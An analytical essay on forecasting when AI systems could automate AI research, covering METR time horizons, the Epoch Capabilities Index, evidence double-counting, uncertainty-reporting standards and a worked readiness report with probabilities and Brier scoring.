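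Doubling times could also get longer. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, will become harder to scale up. A company that uses 2% of its computing power for this can increase the amount tenfold fairly cheaply, but once the share reaches 50%, another tenfold increase requires a much larger total budget.

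### What horizon would a research project require?

The table gives dates for coding tasks, and it isn't obvious which row corresponds to a month-long research project. One reason to choose a longer horizon is that METR times people who are new to the task, while an experienced researcher works faster on a familiar project. If a newcomer would need three times as long, a researcher's month equals a 500-hour task.

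METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different. This supports using an exponential for research, but doesn't show where research is on the curve today.

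On the other hand, the required horizon could be shorter than the project. A laboratory can divide much of a project into pieces, check each one and discard the failures. If no piece takes a person more than a week, a 40-hour horizon might be enough, provided something else can plan the project and judge the pieces. Sceptics and optimists disagree mainly about whether agents can do that planning, and METR's coding tasks do little to test it.

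Forecasters therefore have to choose the required horizon largely by judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by about six months if the doubling time is four months. The change is reasonable if he had good arguments for it, but it would have moved his forecast even if no AI system had improved.

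OpenAI's internal records allow a rough comparison using tasks closer to the target capability than METR's. Its agents' 50% horizon on the company's own research tasks was probably around two hours in October 2026. That horizon would have to double 6.4 times to reach a work month, which would happen in late 2028 at the four-month rate, instead of June 2027 as in the table. If the horizon on these tasks doubles only every seven months, the date is mid-2030.

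Naam's finding that real tasks lag 33-fold behind benchmark-based estimates can also be converted into a delay. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. As Naam acknowledges, even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so in the long run the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. He believes it is. If so, performance on real research is improving more slowly than the benchmark trend, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

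### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

METR's suite covers fairly few models, and its upper limit is already too low. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones can take over as models master the easier ones. It assumes roughly that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect the tests.

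The rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon can also convert ECI growth rates into doubling times for the horizon. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days, and OpenAI's internal trend of 16.4 points implies one every 111 days. If growth were 1.9 times Epoch AI's figure, as might follow from METR's findings at Anthropic, the horizon would double every 69 days. That calculation applies the rule to models on which nobody has checked it.

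A single index also hides differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But on software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. By the five-point rule, Astra's horizon would be about 30% longer than Fable's based on the overall scores, but Fable's would be about 50% longer based on the software scores. Since METR's tasks are mostly software, the software scores are probably the better guide.

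Steady growth in the index doesn't show that AI has had no effect on research, since AI may be making up for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose human researchers once raised the index by 14 points a year and now raise it by only 10. If AI adds the other 4, the index still rises by 14, just as it would if AI added nothing and ideas were as easy to find as before.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has units of constant size. A rise from 150 to 155 points on the index may be a larger or smaller improvement in research ability than a rise from 160 to 165. The index could therefore rise steadily while improvement in research ability speeds up or slows down.

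Acceleration in the index would not prove that AI research was being automated either. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on both because computers can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. That focus can explain the faster progress even if AI systems did none of the research.

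A high index score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead its index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### An audit of the public evidence

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the public data could not support the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions. Costa's audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026.

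Forecasters often predict how capable AI will be from the computing power used to train it. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. The seven systems with both measures are not a random sample, because the gaps depend on what companies disclose and which models METR tests.

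Costa also compared the results for seven systems that METR had measured with both the original suite and the January 2026 revision. On a logarithmic scale, horizons on the revised suite rose 1.206 times as fast as those on the original (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the original suite therefore corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the revised one. A doubling time of 120 days on the original would become about 100 days on the revision. Some of the apparent acceleration since the revision may therefore have come from the new tasks rather than better models, but seven systems are too few to determine how much. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would require about 31 systems.

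The evidence also comes mostly from METR, which supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative findings (73.2%). Costa squares each source's share of the findings and adds the results, which gives 0.542. Findings split evenly among about 1.85 sources (1 / 0.542) would be equally concentrated. METR's findings are useful, but a flaw in its tasks or scoring could affect all of them.

Costa chose the systems by hand, so the percentages apply only to this sample. The preprint's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is that forecasters use a portfolio of measurements. Costa identifies 16 kinds, including computing resources, reliability, cost, safety and effects in the workplace, and argues that none can replace the others.

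For AI research, a portfolio might include METR's horizons to show how performance changes with task length, company records to show how agents handle messy work, shadow evaluations to test judgement, and the pace of new models to show whether these capabilities are speeding up progress. Averaging them into one score would repeat the problem with the Vals RSI Index, where the choice of tasks determined which model came first. Forecasters can learn more by keeping the measures separate and examining what their disagreements mean. If horizons rise but expert grades don't, for example, the forecaster has evidence about how well coding ability carries over to research.

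### Counting the same evidence twice

A portfolio can still make a forecaster overconfident if its measures are not independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI will reach the target capability by a given date. Three indicators then give encouraging results. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely if AI will reach the capability by that date as if it won't.

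A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. If the indicators are independent, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 2 three times, which gives 8 to 4, or 67%. If all three are the same piece of evidence, the forecaster should multiply only once, which gives 2 to 4, or 33%.

Most real cases are somewhere between these extremes, and the general rule is

new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where *L*₂ is how much more likely the second result is if the capability is coming, given that the first result is already known. Similarly, *L*₃ takes both earlier results as known. If *L*₁ is 2 but the others add only 1.3 each, the odds become 3.4 to 4 and the probability is 46%.

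Indicators of AI progress overlap a great deal. Better coding raises a model's METR horizon, its ECI score and its results on most research benchmarks, and many forecasts start from METR's data. A forecaster who treats a long horizon, a high ECI score and a forecast derived from the horizon as three separate signs of progress counts coding ability three times.

Expert opinions can overlap in the same way. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier soon after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that report the most influential new evidence behind the alarm. Anyone who has already taken the report into account should give these revisions much less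 weight, except where the forecasters had other reasons for them. The report is also hard to weigh, as it acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Few forecasts about advanced AI have come due, so nobody can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

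Forecasts of the proxies can be checked against later results, and Cotra's is a useful example. On 14 January 2026, the best model on METR's chart had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Mythos Preview's estimate of "at least 16 hours" followed in May, passing her 20th percentile with more than seven months left in the year.

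Her method was sensible, but her forecast still seems to have been too slow. The forecast can't be scored precisely, though, because METR's old suite could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

Forecasters have also underestimated the effect of AI on research itself. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, though the low end of its range was 1.3.

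How accurate *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, looks so far depends on the measure. It predicted that by July 2026 AI would complete 11-hour coding tasks 80% of the time, and an ECI-based estimate for GPT-6 Astra is also about 11 hours. But Naam points out that 11 hours is 44 times the roughly 15 minutes that OpenAI's agents managed on real research tasks. Kokotajlo's colleagues still describe the scenario as roughly the future they expect, and say events have followed it more closely than they thought they would. Naam draws the opposite conclusion. *AI 2027* predicted a METR-style coding horizon and warned that real work might be much harder, so it would be unfair to call the prediction itself wrong by a factor of 44. The gap does count against using that prediction to estimate when AI will do research.

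Forecasts in broader surveys have also changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, although such machines might seem to make that possible almost immediately. Changes in wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

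The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel of AI experts, found a similar median in spring 2026. Its experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and experienced forecasters expected it by 2047. These dates can't be compared directly with forecasts of automated AI research because they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

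When forecasts keep moving in one direction, forecasters should suspect that they are still reacting too slowly. If they can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier, they should move this year's estimate now. But the record mainly shows that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, so it supports expecting faster growth in the proxies more than it supports expecting those gains to carry over to research.

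### Why fast and slow forecasts differ

In November, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Cotra, quoted by Mother Jones, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" matters because the argument assumes the recent acceleration will continue. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better AI should raise it further, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop this. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, among other parts, so outsiders cannot check this step.

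In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts most of this argument but is less confident in its conclusion. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome instead of a serious possibility.

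Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but not a runaway process. He estimated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of this idea, each gain produces a fraction *f* as much in the next round, so an initial gain *G* grows to

*G* / (1 − *f*)

A gain of ten points grows to 12.5 if *f* is 0.2, and without limit if *f* is 1 or more. Naam made his estimate before METR's November report, which suggests a stronger effect than he had assumed. He still doubts how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

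The main factual disagreement is over how strong this feedback is, and nobody has measured it well. Two researchers at METR say the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their model of AI research. They list several things that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

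A second disagreement is about research judgement. Those who expect fast progress think judgement will improve along with coding, or that many cheap agents can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Sceptics point to the shadow evaluations and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless. A forecaster could expect coding to improve quickly but judgement to improve slowly, and would then expect horizons to rise quickly while people continue to choose the research.

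### Building the range

A forecaster can combine these uncertainties by listing several possible values for each quantity and weighting each combination. Suppose the target is completing a one-month research project about half the time. The forecaster thinks the required coding horizon could be 167, 500 or 2,000 hours and the doubling time could be any of the three in the table, and weights all nine combinations equally. This example is too simple for a real forecast, but it shows the method.

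Six of the nine dates fall before 31 March 2028, OpenAI's deadline for an automated AI researcher, so the probability of success by then is 67%. The median date is January 2028.

This calculation assumes that some coding horizon is long enough. Suppose the forecaster sees a 40% chance that no horizon is, because research needs judgement that coding tasks don't test, and that AI will not have that judgement before 2030. The nine dates then share the remaining 60% of the probability.

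| By | If some coding horizon is enough | With a 40% chance that none is |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 22% | 13% |
| March 2028 | 67% | 40% |
| January 2029 | 89% | 53% |
| February 2030 | 100% | 60% |

The median is now a year later, in January 2029. The forecaster can no longer give a date by which they are 90% confident the capability will have arrived, so the range starts in 2027, but the trend can't be used to set its end.

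The forecaster can then change one assumption at a time to see which matters most. Ruling out the slowest doubling time raises the probability for March 2028 from 40% to 50%. If instead the chance that no coding horizon is enough drops from 40% to 10%, the probability for March 2028 rises to 60%. With these weights, better evidence about whether coding ability carries over to research could change the estimate more than better evidence about how fast coding is improving.

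## Reporting the estimate without passing off proxies as measurements

The 40% probability for March 2028 depends on a time horizon that METR calculated from test results, a growth rate that may not last, and a guess about whether coding ability is enough for research. Someone who sees only the 40% can't tell these apart, and might think somebody has measured how close AI is to doing research. To prevent this, a forecaster can write up the estimate in six steps.

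1. State the target capability, with its conditions and deadline.
2. List each figure used as evidence, and label it as observed, calculated or judged.
3. Say who produced each figure, with which model, harness and budget, and when.
4. Write each inference from a proxy to the target as a separate sentence.
5. Give a range, and name the assumption that affects it most.
6. Say in advance what result would change the estimate, and by how much.

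An observed figure is a direct measurement, such as the 0.8232 bits per byte that Claude Fable 5.2's training program achieved in Vals AI's test. A calculated figure comes from observations and a formula, while a judged figure depends on opinion. Many figures that look observed are actually calculated or judged. METR observes whether an agent completes each task, but calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. OpenAI's success rates for January to July are judged, because an AI agent decided which tasks had succeeded.

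If producing a figure took several steps, the label should reflect the most subjective one. METR's expenditure horizon combines precise training times with contestants' estimates of how long they worked, so it counts as judged. The labels don't rank the evidence by value. An expert's grade for a research paper is judged, but it reflects research ability much more closely than a compression score does.

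A forecaster should report the details of a test beside the score, because they can change it. Costa treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 means very little unless the harness is reported with it. If a company has not published one of these details, the forecaster should say so.

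Writing out the inferences exposes claims that would otherwise go unnoticed. "The trend reaches a work month in June 2027, so AI will do month-long research by then" combines two claims:

- If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, AI will complete month-long coding tasks about half the time by June 2027.
- A system that can complete those coding tasks can also run a month-long research project.

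A reader can accept the coding forecast and still reject the conclusion.

### Claims that outran their tests

Researchers studying self-improving AI often make claims their experiments can't support. The census by Chen and colleagues, whose five claims about self-improvement appear above, covers papers posted up to 17 October 2026. It includes 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement.

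In 81 of the 90 cases (90%), researchers did some testing of the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it. Researchers in only 54 cases (60%) reported using tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes. In 20 cases (22%), researchers reran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results outside it.

The clearest mismatch is in the 26 studies that claim to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, and in 22 the comparison favours the new method. But only four make the kind of comparison the claim requires, in which an earlier and a later improver start from identical systems with the same budget. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

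The 22% is weaker evidence of overclaiming, because Chen and colleagues applied that check to all 90 studies, whether or not a study's researchers claimed their gains were repeatable. Rerunning a loop can also be very expensive if each run trains a model. A missing test doesn't make a claim false, and the census counts only what researchers reported, which may not be everything they did.

Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for the first round of classification, but it was too generous. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements between the person and the assistant, siding with the person in 174. Among the 22 self-described self-improvement studies in this sample, 45% had properly separate test tasks, compared with 60% in the main figures, and 14% had independently checked reruns, compared with 22%. The sample is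 small, but it suggests that the gap between claims and tests is at least as large as the main figures imply.

A system's gain on the tasks used to develop it can lead readers to expect far too much improvement on other tasks. A coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy by 42 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on its 60 development tasks, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because those benchmarks also differ from the development tasks.

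Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that matches each claim to the evidence it needs.

| Claim | What researchers should always report | Studies reporting the main element |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Results for the original and final systems on tasks unused for selection, and how the final grader relates to the judge inside the loop | 54 of 90 |
| Gains accumulate | Independently checked scores at rounds chosen in advance, alongside the loop's own scores | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
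| Gains are repeatable | At least two full reruns from the same start, with the spread of results | 20 of 90 |
| The improver is better | Earlier and later improvers compared from identical starts on equal budgets, with the uncertainty | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| Gains in the improver compound | Repeated comparisons of this kind over a stated period, with total cost | Not measured |

Researchers should also state the scope of each of these claims, how they chose the version they reported, how many candidates they tried and what the work cost. Other requirements depend on the experiment. For example, if a loop scores many candidates, researchers should consider running it with shuffled feedback to see how large a gain chance alone produces. They should also report any repairs people made. In one robotics study, people repaired the harness about twice for every new skill the loop accepted,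 so a reader who didn't know about the repairs would give the loop too much credit.

A forecaster can also use the table to decide what a study is still evidence of. For example, a study presented as evidence of a better improver, but which compared only the first and last systems on new tasks, is still evidence of a better system.

### What existing guidance offers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A company gets a point, half a point or nothing for each. For full marks, it has to report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. It also has to say what would prove its conclusions wrong and describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

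Setting thresholds before the test is the most useful idea for readiness estimates. In an invented example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test, and testers register in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. Similarly, failing a short test of a necessary research step is stronger evidence than passing it.

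Under STREAM, a company can also share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the published document. METR's review of Anthropic worked in a similar way, though readers still had to trust METR.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It also deals mostly with one test at a time and offers little help with combining the results of several into an estimated date. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to AI self-improvement. That is plausible for the descriptions of tests, but thresholds would be harder to set because, as they note, there is more agreement about thresholds for chemical and biological capabilities than for many others.

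*Separating likelihood from confidence.* The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to separate how probable something is (likelihood) from how good the evidence is (confidence) (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). Confidence depends on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and on how far the evidence and experts agree.

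Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the next model will beat a benchmark record, because about half of recent models have done so. The same forecaster gives a 50% chance that the model can choose good research questions, because they have no idea. A single good experiment might move the second estimate to 10% or 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

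They also recommend that authors assess a cause and its effect separately when a finding depends on both. Here, that means giving one estimate for the growth of coding horizons and another for whether a long horizon would be enough for AI research.

The IPCC's idea of agreement is less useful for forecasts of AI research. Climate scientists can often compare many independent lines of evidence, but forecasters of AI research rely heavily on a few sources, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. Critics have also said that IPCC authors applied the uncertainty guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear, as Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?*.

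American intelligence agencies adopted their standards for separating facts from assumptions after the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, which led to a directive called ICD 203.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. When a conclusion depends on an assumption, they have to say what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also consider other explanations, list signs that would change their minds, and explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. These standards apply to readiness estimates almost unchanged.

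Intelligence analysts often write for officials with access to secret sources. Members of the public who read a readiness estimate usually lack that access, so a forecaster has to show them more of the evidence than an intelligence agency would.

The IPCC and ICD 203 also define the same words differently.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
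| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, so it is safer to give the number. ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have low confidence that this is likely," because readers confuse the two. A forecaster can instead give the probability in one sentence and describe the evidence in the next.

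### Three overclaims, rewritten

The three overclaims below are invented, but each is an easy mistake to make with published results.

"AI is 38% of the way to automating AI research." A more accurate version would be:

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.38 on the Vals RSI Index, the highest result as of 15 October 2026. The index averages scores on four engineering tasks, where 0.5 means matching a chosen reference and 1 means reaching a theoretical limit. Vals AI ran the model once on each task. The index does not test whether AI can choose a research question or run a long project, and no score on it corresponds to automated research.

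The new version gives the model, the date and the number of runs, and explains two points on the scale so that a reader can interpret 0.38. It also omits "of the way", because a score can't measure the distance to something not on its scale.

"Claude now runs a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself." The claim should instead read:

Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude did 26% of the company's AI research and engineering by completing most of each task from a general request, with a person correcting and approving the result. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. It found no measured area in which Claude worked with little or no human involvement.

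The rewrite replaces Anthropic's word "leads" with the definition of that level, and adds who did the rating.

"Study proves AI can't do open-ended research." This one needs the most work:

In a July 2026 test, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the OpenClaw harness each worked on the research question from an unpublished AI paper, with six days and $3,000 in API credits. One of each paper's authors rejected the agent's work, mainly for poor research judgement. Nobody gave a skilled person the same time and budget. If the two attempts were independent and representative, the results are compatible with a success rate of up to 78% on such projects, though lower rates fit them better.

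The rewrite replaces "AI" with a particular model, harness and budget, and "can't" with two failures. It keeps the reason for the rejections because that is the most informative result. It includes the 78% so that readers don't take the two failures as proof that the model can't do the task. Readers could easily misuse that figure as evidence of a high success rate, so the sentence also says that lower rates fit the result better.

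All three rewrites are several times longer than the originals. When there is room for only one sentence, "Two AI agents failed to produce acceptable research papers in six days" is short and true.

### A one-page readiness report

The example below uses the one-month project from the earlier forecast. Its probabilities are illustrative because they come from weights chosen to show the method.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
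|---|---|---|
| Target | By 31 March 2028, an AI system can complete one-month AI research projects at least half the time. People supply the question but give no advice after the start. The system costs at most five times as much as employing an experienced researcher for the month. | Definition |
| Test | In at least 10 of 20 projects, outside judges who don't know which report is which rate the system's result at least as highly as the researcher's. | Definition |
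| Direct measurement | None has been published as of November 2026. | Observed |
| Coding | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, METR's older task suite, May 2026. | Calculated |
| Growth | Horizons double every 89 to 196.5 days, depending on the models included. METR, January 2026. | Calculated |
| Company research | Agents complete 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's internal agents, October 2026. No outside check. | Judged |
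| Research judgement | Two papers rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, six days and $3,000 in API credits each. Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026. | Judged |
| Inference about the trend | Research requires a coding horizon of 167, 500 or 2,000 hours. If growth continues, AI reaches these between March 2027 and February 2030. | Judged, then calculated |
| Inference from coding to research | There is a 60% chance that some coding horizon is enough. | Judged, illustrative |
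| Estimate | 40% by 31 March 2028. The estimate ranges from 20% to 60% as the chance that coding is enough goes from 30% to 90%. | Judged, illustrative |
| Other dates | 13% by June 2027, 53% by January 2029 and 60% by February 2030. | Judged, illustrative |
| Quality of evidence | Limited evidence and low agreement, especially on research judgement. | Judged |
| What would change it | If the best available agents earn at least a weak accept on five of ten new shadow evaluations by June 2027, the estimate rises to 73%. If they fall short, it drops to 24%. | Judged, illustrative |

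The page puts the line on direct measurement before the proxies so that readers don't mistake the proxies for measurements. It leaves out the Epoch Capabilities Index and other people's forecasts to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

A full version would explain the weights. For example, the table can't show why 60% is a reasonable chance that coding is enough, and a sceptic would want to see that argument first.

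### When to give no single number

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise scientists to match the form of an answer to the evidence. If scientists don't understand a process well or can't measure it, they should give no number and explain what it depends on. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, they should say that. With better evidence, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution.

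Questions about AI research fall at different points on this ladder. Nobody has a good scale for research judgement, so a forecaster should not put a number on how much of it AI will gain from better coding. METR had enough evidence to give a range for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's coding horizons have a long record to extrapolate from, so Cotra could reasonably give percentiles for the next one.

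By the IPCC's standard, a forecaster with limited evidence and low agreement shouldn't report a probability such as 40%. But ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. ODNI has a point, because a company deciding about a release will act on some probability even if nobody writes it down, and writing it down at least lets others criticise it.

A range is often enough to make a decision. In the earlier example, the company's thresholds were 1% for delaying a release and 80% for replacing its researchers. A range of 20% to 60% lies between them, so whether the true figure is 35% or 45% doesn't affect either decision. If one of the thresholds were 50%, the range would not settle that decision, and the company would have a reason to gather better evidence.

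Averages can also mislead when forecasters disagree about how research works. If one expects automated research in 2027 and another in 2040, the average is 2033 or 2034, which neither considers likely. Reporting both dates, with the assumption behind each, would be more useful.

Some forecasts depend on what people decide to do, so a single number would mix a prediction about technology with one about politics. Sarma and colleagues, in their study of AGI forecasting, recommend asking how dates would change under different policies or levels of investment. For example, a forecaster could give one probability if companies continue at full speed and another if they agree to slow down.

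### When only the headline survives

The obvious objection is that readers will never see the labels. Fortune reported OpenAI's agent-workdays as "research output", and TNW's launch coverage compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. If journalists lose these distinctions within hours, marking a column "calculated" won't preserve them.

The objection is largely right about caveats stated separately from the number. A forecaster can make the number harder to misread by stating the limit in the same sentence. "Claude did 26% of the work, subject to human approval" is almost as short as "Claude led 26% of the work", and an editor can't remove the condition without rewriting the claim. Counts can also help, since "four of 26 studies" shows how small the sample is, which "15% of studies" leaves out.

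A test's name matters even more, because it appears in headlines. If a test is called the "RSI Index", journalists will write about recursive self-improvement regardless of its documentation. "AI engineering index" would be a less exciting but more accurate name.

The forecaster should also write the headline, because otherwise someone else will. ODNI asks analysts to put a clear main message first and holds them responsible for whether readers understand it as intended. An easy way to check is to show the headline to a few people outside the field and ask what it means. If they think the 40% describes how much of AI research is already automated, the forecaster should rewrite it.

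It also helps to state the probability that something won't happen. "A 40% chance that AI can do this by March 2028, and a 60% chance that it can't" is harder to misreport as a prediction that it will. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because the wording of a risk affects how people react to it.

Careful reporting will not stop a company from repeating a misreading that benefits it. But after the headline has spread, critics can still quote the full version of the estimate to show that the forecaster never made the stronger claim. The people making the largest decisions, such as a regulator about to impose a reporting requirement or an investor about to spend billions, also have good reason to read it in full.

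### Scoring and revising the estimate

A forecaster should decide what evidence would change the estimate before seeing it. In the one-page report, the trigger is success on five of ten new shadow evaluations. Suppose the forecaster thinks that agents have a 60% chance of reaching this mark if the target capability will arrive by March 2028, and a 15% chance if it won't. Starting from 40%, success would raise the estimate to

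(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15) ≈ 73%

Failure would lower it to

(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 24%

The forecaster expects success 33% of the time. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is again 40%, which helps confirm that the updates are consistent. If nobody runs the evaluations, the estimate shouldn't change much.

Triggers should be measurable in the same way each time. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. To use the software trigger, people only need to set a success rate and choose a judge. The research trigger is much harder to use because the share automated depends on which tasks are listed.

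Forecasters should state whether each revision reflects new evidence, a change in the measuring instrument, or a change in their assumptions. By Costa's comparison of METR's two task suites, a doubling time of 120 days on the old suite would become about 100 days on the new one. Over the seven doublings from 16 hours to a work year, switching suites would bring the date forward by about 140 days without any model getting better. Kokotajlo's decision to require a one-year horizon instead of a three-year one was a change of assumption. Without these reasons, readers may interpret an earlier date as a sign of faster progress.

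Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people anchor on previous values and that groups converge too quickly on a shared view. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the group discusses it. A team that updates a readiness report every few months could have each member do this before looking at the previous estimate.

Once the deadline has passed, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a forecast with several dates gives more results to score. The table shows scores averaged over the four dates in the one-page report.

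| Forecast | AI reaches the target in mid-2028 | AI has not reached it by February 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 13%, 40%, 53% and 60%, allowing for the possibility that no coding horizon is enough | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 22%, 67%, 89% and 100%, assuming that some coding horizon is enough | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 50% for every date | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident forecast does slightly better if the trend carries over to research and far worse if it doesn't. The four dates still depend on one underlying event, so together they are closer to one test of the forecaster than to four.

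The forecaster needs to know before 2030 whether the method works, so they should also publish predictions that can be checked within months, such as the next model's coding horizon or its grades in the next shadow evaluation. They should score predictions about coding and research judgement separately. A forecaster who predicts coding horizons well but keeps overestimating the grades probably assumes that coding ability carries over to research more than it does. They should then lower the 60% in the one-page report, even if their coding predictions are all accurate.
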